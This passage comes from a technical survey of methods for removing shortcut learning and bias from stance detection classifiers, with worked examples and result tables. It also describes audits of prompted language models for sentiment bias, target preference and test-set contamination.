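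In an invented example, the tweet "Judge blocks merger" is labelled refute and the tweet "Judge refuses to block merger" is labelled support. The shortcut model responds to "block" and gives both tweets a probability of 0.8 for refute, 0.1 for support and 0.1 for comment. The main classifier gives each tweet 0.6 for the correct label, 0.3 for the opposite label and 0.1 for comment.

| | "Judge blocks merger" | "Judge refuses to block merger" |
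|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model, correct label | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Main classifier, correct label | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Team, correct label | 0.48 / 0.52 = 0.92 | 0.06 / 0.31 = 0.19 |
| Error in ordinary training | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Error in product of experts | 0.08 | 0.81 |

Ordinary training would give both tweets equal weight. With product of experts, the second tweet influences the main classifier's training about ten times as much as the first, which strongly favors learning how "refuses to" changes the sentence's meaning.

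Clark and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that, once the label is known, the shortcut features are independent of everything else in the example. They also drop a term for how common each label is, partly because their inference labels are evenly balanced. Both steps are doubtful for stance detection, because a text-only shortcut model uses the same text that the main classifier must interpret, and almost half of the SemEval-2016 training tweets are labelled "against". Without the dropped term, the main classifier learns to rely on the shortcut model to account for label frequency, but the shortcut model is removed at test time.

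Clark and colleagues tested a case where the independence assumption fails by adding a second code word that revealed whether the first was reliable. When the first was unreliable, the main classifier learned to offset the other classifier's expected error, so it gave the label suggested by the first code word an average probability of 22.5%, when the correct probability was 33%.

Their learned-mixin method lets the main classifier decide how far to trust the shortcut model on each example:

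p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

The weight g(x) is never negative. A weight of 1 gives product of experts, and at 0 the shortcut model has no effect. For the second tweet in the table, a weight of 0.5 would raise the team's probability of support from 0.19 to 0.39. In the experiment with two code words, the weight went to 0 when the first word was unreliable and to about 1.9 otherwise, and the over-correction disappeared.

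The classifier can also set g(x) near 0 for every input and learn the shortcut itself. To discourage this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss, λH(softmax(g(x) log b)), where H is entropy. Entropy is highest when all labels are equally likely, so the penalty pushes the shortcut model's contribution away from an even split. The penalty's strength, λ, is hard to set. They chose it on the test data, which they acknowledge as an important caveat, and their values range from 0.005 to 2 across datasets.

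Confidence regularisation keeps the easy examples but makes the classifier less sure of them. The builder first trains a teacher, an ordinary classifier of the same type as the main one, and records its probabilities q. If β is the shortcut model's probability for the correct label, the main classifier trains towards softened probabilities:

s(label) = q(label)^(1−β) / sum over all labels of q^(1−β)

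On "Judge blocks merger", β is 0.8. If the teacher gives refute a probability of 0.90 and the other labels 0.05 each, the softened target for refute is 0.47. On "Judge refuses to block merger", β is 0.1, and a teacher probability of 0.60 for support becomes 0.58. Apart from the shortcut model, the method has no settings to tune. However, it carries over the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher mislabels a counterexample, the low β leaves the wrong answer almost unchanged.

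### Results on fact checking

Fact checking is probably the closest of the original test tasks to stance, because it too has two inputs, one of which often gives the label away. Utama and colleagues compared the methods on the FEVER dataset and on the symmetric set by Schuster and colleagues, in which the claim alone gives nothing away. These are accuracies averaged over five runs:

| Method | FEVER | Symmetric set |
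|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8% | 57.9% |
| Reweighting by word pairs | 85.5% | 61.7% |
| Product of experts | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Learned-mixin | 83.1% | 60.4% |
| Confidence regularisation | 86.4% | 60.5% |

Reweighting matched product of experts on the symmetric set and reduced performance on ordinary data far less, so it makes sense to try it before more elaborate methods. All four methods produced modest gains, and the learned-mixin results had a standard deviation of 2.4 points across runs.

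Confidence regularisation did worse on the duplicate questions, this time without the added pairs. On non-duplicates that share most of their words, BERT's accuracy was 9.8%, compared with 19.8% with confidence regularisation and 49.9% with product of experts. But product of experts also lowered accuracy on duplicates from 96.9% to 71.0%. Utama and colleagues attributed the weak result for confidence regularisation to a shortage of examples free of the shortcut. Their shortcut model gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of the training questions, compared with 12% for an inference dataset, so most of the softened targets were close to an even split. A confident text-only model on WT–WT could cause the same problem.

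The shortcut model must also not memorise its training data. Clark and colleagues warn about this, although their own shortcut models were mostly too simple for it to matter. A text-only BERT trained on 2,914 tweets is complex enough to memorise them. If it fits every training tweet, b is near 1 for all of them and the main classifier has almost nothing to learn from. Splitting the training data into parts and scoring each part with a shortcut model trained on the others avoids this.

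### CRAB: subtracting the text's direct effect

Yuan, Zhao and Qin designed CRAB (counterfactual reasoning and adversarial bias learning) specifically for stance, in the debiasing paper of December 2022. It starts from a causal graph with three routes to the stance:

- text → stance, the route of label leakage
- target → stance, the route of target leakage
- text and target → their combination → stance, the route a classifier should use

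A separate branch of the network scores each label along each route, giving the scores J_text, J_target and J_both. CRAB combines them as Y = log σ(J_text + J_target + J_both), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The total effect of an input is the score with the text and target present minus the score with both absent. The text's direct effect is the score with only the text branch active minus the same empty score. Subtracting the second effect from the first cancels the empty score:

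total effect − direct effect = Y(text, target, both) − Y(text only)

A neural network has no natural output for a missing input, so CRAB replaces the missing branches with a learned constant. The constant is the same for every label, so it doesn't make any label more likely than another. At test time, CRAB chooses the label with the largest difference.

Consider a tweet that mocks Hillary Clinton over her deleted emails, paired with the target atheism. The correct label is "none". In this invented calculation the constant is 0:

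| | Favour | Against | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| J_text | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| J_target + J_both | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of all branches | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Y, all branches | −2.13 | −0.05 | −0.31 |
| Y, text only | −1.31 | −0.05 | −0.69 |
| Difference | −0.81 | 0.00 | 0.38 |

With all the branches, "against" scores highest because of the mocking tone. The text branch alone accounts for that entire score, so subtracting its output leaves zero and the answer changes to "none".

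The formula can also over-correct, because log σ flattens at high values. Suppose the target is Clinton, and J_target + J_both is 2 for "against" and 0.2 for "none". Every branch total now points to "against". But the difference is 0.04 for "against" and 0.10 for "none", so CRAB would answer "none". Training can adjust the branches to avoid this, and CRAB's scores on ordinary tweets suggest that it doesn't happen often. Tweets with an obvious stance would still be a useful test.

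### Keeping useful features out of the subtraction

The text branch would normally learn good evidence as well as shortcuts, and the subtraction would remove both. Yuan and colleagues therefore define a shortcut feature as one that helps predict stance but doesn't help with two simpler tasks: deciding whether the tweet mentions the target and whether it takes any stance towards the target. Neither task needs new annotation, because text matching provides the labels for the first and the existing stance labels provide those for the second.

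Two small classifiers attempt these tasks using the text branch's representation. A gradient reversal layer between the branch and the classifiers passes the representation forward unchanged but flips the sign of the training signal on the way back, so the branch changes in the opposite direction from what would help the classifiers. The branch should end up with features that predict stance but are poor for both simpler tasks, and CRAB subtracts those features.

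This definition misses one text-only cue for "none", the absence of any opinion in a tweet. That cue also helps with the second simpler task, so gradient reversal pushes it out of the text branch and the subtraction does not remove it.

Yuan and colleagues had earlier used the same two tasks in the opposite way. Their SSR system, from the paper that introduced the six challenge sets, trains the main classifier to do well on both tasks as extra supervision. With 10% of the training data, SSR beat BERT by 3.3 points, and BERT needed about 60% of the data to match it.

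### How the methods compare on SemEval-2016

Yuan and colleagues ran the general-purpose methods on stance data for the SSR paper, and their later paper added CRAB. The table also includes Stancy, an ordinary stance classifier that compares its representation of the tweet alone with that of the tweet and target together. The table omits the set of text-only failures because of the doubts about how that set was created.

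| Method | Original test | Rare words | Opinion aimed elsewhere | Donald Trump | Replaced targets | Negated targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.2 | 51.7 | 42.6 | 28.1 | 47.1 | 17.4 |
| Stancy | 70.3 | 59.8 | 44.7 | 32.3 | 49.5 | 19.7 |
| Product of experts | 69.0 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 19.4 | 46.7 | 19.5 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty | 64.9 | 47.5 | 33.8 | 36.8 | 35.0 | 25.4 |
| Confidence regularisation | 70.2 | 61.3 | 41.2 | 36.3 | 34.2 | 19.5 |
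| SSR | 71.4 | 56.1 | 46.6 | 37.7 | 59.7 | 17.6 |
| CRAB | 71.5 | 64.4 | 46.6 | 40.8 | 56.9 | 18.0 |

Product of experts scored only slightly below BERT on the original test but nine points below it on Trump, the unseen target. Learned-mixin beat BERT by almost nine points on Trump but scored four points lower on the original test. Stancy, which has no debiasing, beat product of experts on every set in the table. Of the methods built for other tasks, only confidence regularisation beat BERT on both the original test and Trump, but it did much worse on replaced targets.

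CRAB and SSR are the most consistent, but the papers report averages over five seeds without their spread, so the 0.1-point gap between them on the original test can't be treated as a real difference. CRAB's 12.7-point gain on Trump is much larger. About nine points of it come from the subtraction, since CRAB scored 37.2 without gradient reversal or the two simpler tasks. That version did better than full CRAB on rare words (65.7) and on opinions aimed elsewhere (48.1). The adversarial part therefore helps with the new target but not reliably with difficult tweets on old ones.

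Using the two simpler tasks without gradient reversal was worse than leaving them out. The score on the original test set fell to 67.7, presumably because the text branch learned useful features and CRAB then subtracted them.

The pooled scores understate CRAB's advantage over BERT. Yuan and colleagues also give scores for each of the five original targets, and averaging them gives a different picture:

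| Method | Pooled score | Average over five targets |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, text only | 67.8 | 57.5 |
| BERT, text and target | 69.2 | 55.6 |
| CRAB | 71.5 | 62.9 |

CRAB's lead grows from 2.2 points to 7.3. Giving BERT the target lowers its per-target average, so the small gain in its pooled score may come from learning which targets are unpopular rather than from relating tweets to them.

CRAB doesn't remove the target branch's direct effect, because the text-only score it subtracts from the full score doesn't include that branch. Subtracting that effect too would be a natural extension.

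None of the methods can handle negated targets, where the best score is 25.4. The two simpler tasks, detecting whether a tweet mentions a target and whether it takes a stance towards it, don't help because their answers are the same for "atheism" and "not atheism".

### Training for unseen targets

Adversarial training can also remove information about the target. In *Adversarial Learning for Zero-Shot Stance Detection on Social Media*, Allaway, Srikanth and McKeown (2021) built TOAD, a small recurrent network that learns to predict stance while a second classifier, the discriminator, is trained to identify the target from the same representation. Gradient reversal changes the representation so that the target is harder for the discriminator to identify. The main part of the loss is L_stance − ρL_target, where ρ grows during training, so the network first learns to predict stance and then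 training puts increasing weight on removing information about the target.

Stance still depends on the target, so TOAD feeds the target back in just before the final prediction. Without that connection, its score fell by 10.2 points on Trump and 7.8 on Clinton. TOAD also needs about 2,000 unlabelled tweets on the new target, which are much easier to get than labelled ones.

Allaway and colleagues held out each SemEval-2016 target in turn. The scores are averages of favour and against F1:

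| Held-out target | TOAD without adversary | TOAD | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | 41.5 | 49.5 | 40.1 |
| Hillary Clinton | 49.3 | 51.2 | 49.6 |
| Feminist movement | 43.0 | 54.1 | 41.9 |
| Legalization of abortion | 39.2 | 46.2 | 44.8 |
| Atheism | 39.8 | 46.1 | 55.2 |
| Climate change is a real concern | 29.7 | 30.9 | 37.3 |

The adversary raised the average by about six points, with statistically significant gains on Trump, feminism and abortion. It helped less on Clinton, where it also removed less information about the target. TOAD has about 0.5% as many parameters as BERT, and it scores higher than BERT on four targets but nine points lower on atheism.

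Based on the label counts, always predicting "favour" on climate change would score 37.3, the same as BERT and higher than TOAD. A classifier can still carry over a tendency to predict "against" even when its representation hides the target.

Labelling more tweets on existing targets may help about as much as CRAB's debiasing method. BERT scored 28.1 on Trump when Yuan and colleagues used the 2,914 tweets in the official training set, and CRAB scored 40.8 with the same set. BERT scored 40.1 when Allaway and colleagues drew on all 4,163 tweets about the other five targets, though the two groups' setups also differ in other ways.

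Contrastive training can reduce a classifier's reliance on topic words without discarding them. It teaches a network to give similar representations to different versions of the same text and dissimilar ones to different texts. In *Zero-shot stance detection based on cross-domain feature enhancement by contrastive learning*, Zhao, Zou and colleagues (2022) create the extra versions by masking topic words, so the network learns patterns of expression that don't depend on the subject. A second encoder reads the unmasked text, and the classifier combines the two, which keeps evidence that would be lost if the topic words were simply deleted. They report better results than competing systems on four stance benchmarks.

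*Relative Counterfactual Contrastive Learning for Mitigating Pretrained Stance Bias in Stance Detection* (2024) applies contrastive training to a different source of error, the associations with stance that a language model learned in pretraining. Balancing the stance dataset wouldn't remove these associations, because the model already had them before it was trained on that dataset.

### Asking whether two texts agree

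Another option is to switch to same-side classification, where the classifier only decides whether two arguments agree. Stein, Ajjour and colleagues proposed the task in *Same Side Stance Classification*, hoping it would carry over to new topics. The task also helps against leakage if each argument appears equally often in agreeing and disagreeing pairs, because then neither argument alone predicts the answer, and neither does the topic.

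In Stein and colleagues' competition, the best systems were right on 77% of pairs when the training and test topics were the same. When systems were trained on abortion and tested on gay marriage, the best system was right on 73%. The researchers took the small difference as support for their idea, but left open whether the systems were using artefacts of the dataset.

They probably were. Körner, Wiedemann and colleagues (2021), in *On Classifying whether Two Texts are on the Same Side*, found that when they split the pairs at random, both arguments in 97% of the test pairs also occurred in training, paired with other arguments. They trained the same type of model, ALBERT, on several different splits:

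| Arguments in the test pairs | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Both seen in training, in other pairs | 86.6 |
| One seen in training | 64.5 |
| Both new, same topics | 61.4 |
| Both new, different topic | 61.0 to 62.3 |

The 25-point drop is much better evidence of an overlap problem than the earlier comparison between different systems, because the model stays the same. The model can learn the two camps within each debate and recognise which camp an argument belongs to. One debate supplied 17,187 training pairs built from 251 arguments, and accuracy on pairs from the five largest debates was close to 100%.

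Another shortcut is to treat similarly worded texts as taking the same side. Körner and colleagues wrote 175 pairs by paraphrasing, negating or quoting 25 short arguments about gay marriage. The model classified 43.4% of the pairs correctly, while always answering "different" would have been right on 57%. Of the 100 pairs that took opposite sides, it labelled 77 as taking the same side, including many where one text simply negated the other.

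Same-side classification removes leakage from a single text but introduces shortcuts based on how the two texts match. It also doesn't reveal which side either text takes unless someone labels at least one reference argument for every new target.

### Newer methods

Debiasing for stance detection is still a small field, and *Rethinking stance detection* (2025) calls correcting biased predictions an emerging area. Most of the more general debiasing methods from 2025 and 2026 try to work without a hand-built model of the shortcut.

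InterpoLL has the broadest comparison, but not on stance data. Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, train a small, weak model and assume that the examples it gets right follow a shortcut. During training, they blend the representation of each such example with that of a randomly chosen example that has the same label but that the weak model got wrong:

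z = (1 − λ) × easy example + λ × hard example, with λ drawn between 0 and 0.5

On the symmetric version of the fact-checking data, InterpoLL raised BERT's accuracy from 55.9% to 68.7%, compared with 61.9% for product of experts and 62.4% for confidence regularisation. Accuracy on ordinary data fell by only 0.6 points. These results make InterpoLL promising for stance detection. However, it blends examples that share a label, and two tweets labelled "against" may have different targets, so a builder should test whether blending only tweets with the same target works better.

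*Let Samples Speak* (2025) assumes that a biased network's strongest features are the spurious ones. If so, examples with the usual shortcut cluster near the centre of their class and the exceptions lie further out, so the method can identify the exceptions without bias labels. The method isn't specific to stance detection, where its assumption is risky because a tweet's strongest feature may be a plain statement of the author's position.

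*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) instead looks for unknown shortcuts in a trained network by breaking its internal representations into concepts, then suppresses the suspicious concepts without retraining. All its tests use images. For stance detection, the audits of words and sentiment already reveal suspected shortcuts, so the builder can see what they are before applying any training method.

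### Whether debiasing discards useful knowledge

A correlation that is unreliable on new targets can still help on familiar ones, as "pro-life" does in the abortion debate. In the SSR paper, Yuan and colleagues give this as the reason product of experts and learned-mixin did worse on the original test. They say that methods that give less weight to shortcut features also affect useful ones.

Utama and colleagues reply that the loss is avoidable. In their experiments, the fall in ordinary accuracy under product of experts came largely from easy examples, which contributed little to the classifier's training. Confidence regularisation, which keeps training on those examples, preserved accuracy on inference and fact checking and scored one point above BERT on the original SemEval test. Their argument is weaker for datasets where nearly every example fits the shortcut, as with the duplicate questions.

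Product of experts also preserves what was learned about the shortcuts, because the shortcut model still exists. When Utama and colleagues added that model back at test time, accuracy on ordinary test data recovered, but the failures on the challenge set returned. A builder could use both models together for familiar targets from the same source as the training data, and the main classifier alone for new targets. Using both wouldn't be safe for a familiar target that tweets often discuss alongside another target.

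A more precise model of the shortcut also reduces the loss. Clark and colleagues tried two shortcut models on a question-answering dataset with misleading sentences added. One used all the words shared with the question, and the other ignored pronouns and numbers. The narrower model raised the score on the misleading passages from 48.3 to 51.8 and the ordinary score from 74.1 to 75.9. They had tailored it to how the misleading sentences were written, so these gains are optimistic. For stance detection, a text-only BERT is about as broad as a shortcut model can be, since using one means treating all evidence in the text as suspect. A model restricted to words that people have judged irrelevant, such as "billion" in the merger tweets, would be a better starting point.

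### Choosing a method without tuning on the challenge set

If a builder tries ten settings and keeps the one with the best challenge score, that score no longer shows how the classifier will do on a new problem. Clark and colleagues suggest tuning on development data with a related but different shift. A stance dataset with several targets makes this fairly easy:

1. Set a limit on the acceptable loss on ordinary development data before training anything. One point might be reasonable for a classifier that will mostly see familiar targets, and more for one meant for new targets.
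2. Hold out each training target in turn, and train every candidate on the others. Include an undebiased classifier and simple reweighting among the candidates.
3. Reject candidates that exceed the limit. Of the rest, choose the one with the best average over the held-out targets, unless its worst target is much worse than a rival's.
4. If the leading candidates differ by less than the spread between random seeds, take the one with the fewest settings.
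5. Retrain it on all the training targets, and score it on the challenge set once.

TOAD's selection rule is useful for adversarial training. Allaway and colleagues gave higher ranks to settings with high stance scores and low discriminator scores on the training targets. They rejected settings where the discriminator's F1 fell below 0.01, because they suspected that the representation had lost too much information.

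Holding out targets tests whether a classifier transfers to new targets, but not whether it can give one tweet different labels for different targets. If the application needs that, the builder should also write a small development set of crossed text-target pairs, using texts and targets that don't appear in the challenge set.

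## Checking language models that are prompted rather than trained on the data

A prompted language model receives an instruction, a text and a target, and answers without training on the dataset. It therefore can't learn from the labels that most SemEval-2016 tweets on climate change are favourable, or that the word "agreement" tends to go with the label "unrelated" in WT–WT. But it has associations from pretraining, such as a link between angry language and opposition, or between a politician's name and criticism. Worked examples in the prompt can also introduce some of the dataset's patterns.

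The text-only test can't be applied directly to prompted models, because it depends on retraining the model. Researchers instead compare the model's answers across groups of texts, or change one part of the input and see whether the answer changes.

### Measuring a lean towards one label

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Biases of Large Language Models in Stance Detection*, looked for such associations in GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2, two models that are now well out of date. They grouped the test texts by sentiment or by target and calculated the recall for each label within each group. Their measure is the standard deviation of those recalls:

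RStd = √[ (1/K) × Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² ]

Here K is the number of labels, rᵢ is the recall for label i and r̄ is the mean of the recalls. Suppose a model finds 90% of the favour tweets, 50% of the against tweets and 40% of the neutral ones among tweets with positive sentiment. The mean is 60, the deviations are 30, −10 and −20, and the mean of their squares is 467, so the RStd is √467, or 21.6. Averaging the RStd over the positive, neutral and negative sentiment groups gives a score for sentiment, and averaging it over targets gives one for target preference.

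With a plain instruction, GPT-3.5 had a sentiment-bias score of 27.1 on SemEval-2016, 23.7 on P-Stance and 28.7 on VAST. The score measures the size of the bias but not its direction, so Li and colleagues also compared the recalls for each sentiment group with those for the whole dataset. The models leaned towards "favour" on positive texts and "against" on negative ones.

A high RStd doesn't by itself show that sentiment is responsible. GPT-3.5's RStd on SemEval-2016 was 29.4 for positive tweets, 25.2 for neutral and 26.8 for negative, and a model that overused one label regardless of tone could produce similar figures. The P-Stance results are more convincing, at 33.8 for positive tweets and 13.9 for negative. P-Stance has two labels, so the RStd is half the gap between their recalls, and the gap was about 68 points on positive tweets and 28 on negative ones. This difference may partly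 arise because positive tweets that oppose their target are harder to classify, since they often do so by praising someone else.

A low RStd isn't reassuring either, because a model can get one by doing about equally badly on every label. GPT-3.5 did this on atheism, with an RStd of 5.8 and an F1 of 27.5.

Li and colleagues report that F1 tends to fall as the two scores rise, with correlations of −0.40 for sentiment and −0.53 for target preference over 97 sets of results. Uneven recall tends to lower F1 anyway, and many of the sets come from the same models and texts, so this is weak evidence that removing the bias would improve performance.

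### Whether a better prompt helps

Li and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. One was a warning to judge only from the text and leave out any "inherent attitude" towards the target. The other was a set of four worked examples with reasoning. These are the target-preference scores, where lower is better:

| Model | Prompt | SemEval-2016 | P-Stance | VAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Plain | 22.6 | 5.4 | 28.4 |
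| GPT-3.5 | Warning | 21.9 | 5.8 | 26.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Worked examples | 13.5 | 6.6 | 8.4 or 18.4 |
| LLaMA-2 | Plain | 17.6 | 9.1 | 7.8 or 17.8 |
| LLaMA-2 | Warning | 16.4 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| LLaMA-2 | Worked examples | 27.6 | 11.6 | 9.6 |

(Two cells have two values because the paper gives different figures in different places.)

Their conclusion that prompting is ineffective is fair for the warning, which made little difference, but not for the worked examples. On VAST, the examples cut GPT-3.5's unevenness score by at least 10 points and raised its F1 from 49.9 to 69.9. On SemEval-2016, they raised LLaMA-2's unevenness score by 10 points. The same kind of prompt can therefore help one model and harm another, so a builder has to test the combination of prompt and model they intend to use.

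Li and colleagues treated all of VAST's topics as one group, so the score in the VAST column reflects a general lean towards some labels rather than target preference. GPT-3.5 may simply have learned from the worked examples when to answer "neutral".

### Correcting the answers with a trained network

Their own remedy, FACTUAL, adds a small trained model after the language model. The language model gives a stance and its reasons. A RoBERTa network then reads the text together with that answer and outputs a final stance. Li and colleagues trained this "calibration network" on the dataset's labels plus two kinds of rewritten examples, both generated by GPT-3.5:

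- The text has different words and emotions and the target has a new wording, but the label stays the same.
- The text has minimal changes that reverse its stance, and training pushes the network away from the original label.

Three people checked 500 of the rewrites. The first kind followed the instruction in 91% of cases and the second in 89%. It isn't clear what reversing the stance would mean for a text that has none.

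| System | SemEval-2016, held-out targets | VAST |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with worked examples | 71.5 | 70.1 |
| With the network, original data only | 61.4 | 77.5 |
| With the network and rewritten examples | 72.5 | 80.0 |

On SemEval-2016, a correction network trained only on the original tweets made the language model's predictions ten points worse on new targets, presumably because it had learned some of the dataset's shortcuts. Adding the rewritten examples to its training data recovered the loss and gained one more point. On VAST, the correction gained ten points, but some of that probably comes from learning how VAST was put together, including its mismatched neutral pairs, since RoBERTa trained on VAST without a prompted model scored 73.2. A correction trained on the dataset reintroduces the dataset's correlations, so it should be tested like any other trained classifier.

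### Dialect and reading level

A model might also associate a stance with the kind of person who seems to be writing. In *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT-3.5 and four small open models. They identified P-Stance tweets in African American English with an existing classifier, and sorted debate posts and other political tweets into four levels of complexity with a readability formula. They then drew 1,000 samples with equal group sizes and equal numbers of favour and against texts.

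Their measure, equal opportunity, is the recall for a stance in one group minus the recall for the same stance in the other texts. Zero means no difference. These are the averages of its absolute value:

| | Mistral | Llama 3 | Falcon | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text complexity | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Dialect | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |

The results of Dubreuil and colleagues are much weaker than their abstract's claim that the models associate African American English with opposition to Donald Trump. They describe "very little bias" on dialect, and the link to Trump is a small effect in Flan-T5 alone. Only 339 tweets were in African American English. If these divide evenly over three politicians and two stances, there are about 56 tweets for each combination, and chance alone would produce an average difference of roughly 0.04 or 0.05.

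The effect of complexity is larger. Most of the models were less likely to recognise opposition to marijuana in simply written posts, and for Mistral the difference reached −0.4. But the dataset has only about 180 posts against marijuana. If a tenth of them are simply written, as in the whole dataset, the figure is based on only about 20 simple posts. Those posts may also make different arguments from the complex ones. Rewriting the same post at two reading levels would separate the effect of style from that of content.

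Some of the models also did not follow the instruction to choose a side. Llama 3 gave neither "favour" nor "against" on 61% of the P-Stance tweets, so its results depend partly on which tweets it assigned a side.

### Direct and indirect texts

In *SICI*, Niu and Zhang (2026) studied how errors change as the stance becomes harder to infer. They measured this difficulty with an index that combines seven ratings from 0 to 4, including whether the text names the target, whether it is mainly about the target and how much background knowledge it needs. The index is a weighted sum of the mean rating (weight 0.65) and the highest rating (weight 0.35), divided by 4. GPT-4o-mini supplied the ratings, which agreed fairly well with those of two other language models (Krippendorff's alpha 0.77), but no people checked them.

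These are GPT-4o-mini's predictions on SemEval-2016 for some ranges of the index:

| Index | Answered "against" | Answered "none" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 61% | 1% | 86% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 70% | 17% | 57% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 67% | 29% | 52% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 43% | 55% | 38% |
| 0.8–1.0 | 23% | 75% | 38% |

Niu and Zhang conclude that models wrongly answer "against" on easier texts and default to "none" on indirect ones. The second claim is well supported, since 68 of the 87 indirect tweets labeled "against" got the answer "none". The first is less clear for the easiest tweets, because 57% of the test tweets really are against their target. The evidence for it is clearer in the 0.3 to 0.4 range, where GPT-4o-mini answered "against" 81% of the time. The exact percentages need some caution, because the ranges in the full table add up to at least 1,667 tweets, while the test set has only 1,249.

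GPT-4o, the stronger model, answered "against" only 51% of the time between 0.3 and 0.4, but it answered "none" on 84% of the tweets between 0.7 and 0.8. On VAST, "none" is usually the right answer for such texts (250 of the 288 most indirect examples have that label), so the tendency to answer "none" looks like competence there even though it looks like a failure on the tweets.

Niu and Zhang then compared 15 prompting methods, counting the plain prompt, on 187 of the hardest SemEval tweets. They set one aside because of a formatting failure. None of the others beat the plain prompt's accuracy of 58.3%:

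- taking a majority vote over repeated answers also scored 58.3%
- adding Wikipedia text scored 57.8%
- worked examples and a debate between several copies of the model each scored 47.1%
- a debate between "cultural camps" scored 31.0%, after answering "favour" 105 times when only five tweets had that label

About half of these tweets have the label "none", so always giving that answer would score about 50%.

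Several methods mostly replaced one error with the other. In the cases where Niu and Zhang used a prompt that asked whether the text was really about the target, the model answered "none" 92% of the time, though "none" was the right label for only 46% of those cases. Using such prompts selectively still raised macro F1 on SemEval-2016 and VAST combined from 0.592 to 0.630, by offsetting the model's general bias towards "against". This gain may be useful, but it depends on the mix of labels and is weak evidence of how the model would perform on another dataset.

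Extra context in a prompt can also become a cue. *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media* tested four open models and found that a short description of the target raised macro F1 on SemEval-2016 by an average of 5.1 points. Adding other tweets by the same user made no difference on average, though the effect varied widely between models. The paper also cites Nguyen and Kim (2025), who found that adding Wikipedia or web excerpts lowered performance by up to 27.9 points because the models tended to predict the stance of the excerpt.

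### Models from 2026

The models in the SICI study were one to three years old when it appeared. In the comparison that included GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5, Li and colleagues also counted how often each model confused favour with against in 2,584 Chinese conversations:

| Model | All errors (from accuracy) | Favour and against confused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 655 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 710 | 101 |
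| Jev | 1,075 | 373 |

Jev is a specialised model that chooses from a fixed list of options. GPT-5.6 almost never mistook one side for the other. About 95% of its errors were in judging whether the speaker took a side at all, a problem that prompting also failed to fix in the SICI study. GPT-5.6 also did worse when the target was a full claim (70.7 macro F1) than when it was a noun phrase (78.0).

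These results make it unlikely that GPT-5.6 relies on a crude sentiment shortcut on this dataset, since a model that did would often confuse favour with against where tone and stance disagree. But the study didn't test this directly, because it didn't vary the tone or the target while keeping everything else fixed.

### Whether the model has seen the answers

SemEval-2016 has been public for a decade, so a language model may have been trained on it. In *Can we trust the evaluation on ChatGPT?*, Aiyappa, An and colleagues (2023) compared versions of ChatGPT from before and after another team had tested it on the same tweets. On three targets, the version of 30 January 2023 scored 8 to 9 points higher than the version in the earlier study. By 13 February, the average gain over the earlier study had fallen to 1.9 points. On P-Stance, the change was 0.3 points.

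The rise could mean that OpenAI had trained on the other team's queries, or that the model had improved. Aiyappa and colleagues say that their results can neither prove nor rule out leakage, because OpenAI doesn't disclose the training data. They also changed their procedure, putting many tweets into each chat session in January but opening a new session for every tweet in February.

Researchers can search an open model's training data. In *Benchmarking zero-shot stance detection with FlanT5-XXL*, Aiyappa, Senthilmani and colleagues (2024) searched the web text used to pretrain FlanT5-XXL for the SemEval tweets and for #SemST, a hashtag that appears on every tweet in the dataset and almost nowhere else. They found neither, though they did find the competition's web page. The pretraining text dates from April 2019, before the P-Stance tweets existed, so it can't include them. But the model's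 later instruction training included other stance datasets, with arguments about abortion and news articles about global warming, so the model had been trained on the task even if not on these tweets.

How much leakage matters depends on whether the labels leak too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoreEval*, deliberately trained eight open models on the SemEval-2016 test set:

| What the models saw | Change in macro F1 on stance |
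|---|---|
| Test texts with labels, compared with no training | +18.5 to +38.3 |
| Test texts with labels, added to the normal training set | +5.2 to +11.6 |
| Test texts without labels | −0.3 to +0.4 |

The first row combines the effects of memorisation and learning the task, so the second is a better estimate of the harm. The last row suggests that seeing the tweets alone has little effect. This is somewhat reassuring if a model was trained on old tweets from Twitter, but less so if it was trained on a copy of the dataset, which usually has the labels next to the texts.

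Zhao and colleagues also rewrote the test items around newer events while trying to keep the labels. Models prompted without training on the data scored noticeably lower on stance in the rewritten items. Contamination could explain the drop, but so could unfamiliar events or rewrites that no longer fit their labels. Human checkers accepted 96% of the stance labels in their sample, so mismatched labels could account for a small part of the drop.

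### An audit for a prompted model

Each of these tests changes one thing and needs no access to the model's training data:

| Change | Correct result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the target for one with a different correct label | The answer changes | The model answers from the text alone |
| Rewrite the text in a neutral tone, keeping its stance | The answer stays the same | The model relies on sentiment |
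| Hide the text and keep the target | "None" | The model has a preference about the target |
| Use texts written after the model's training ended | Accuracy stays about the same | The model has memorised old items or lacks recent knowledge |

The best way to test the effect of swapping the target is to use the crossed pairs described earlier and score each group as a whole. Reversing the question is a useful extra check. Aiyappa and colleagues found that FlanT5-XXL scored 82.2 when asked whether a tweet was in favour of Hillary Clinton but 63.0 when asked whether it was against her, although the two questions should lead to the same stance.

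Another test is to rewrite tweets in a neutral tone and see whether the model's answers change. Any rewording changes some answers, so the test needs a control. Suppose an auditor neutralises 200 tweets and the model changes its answer on 30. If paraphrases that keep the original tone change 18 answers, only about 12 changes, or 6% of the tweets, can be attributed to sentiment. The rewrites need the same blind labelling as the crossed pairs. It also helps to check the direction of the changes, because a model that relies on sentiment should switch from "favour" most often when the rewrite removes praise.

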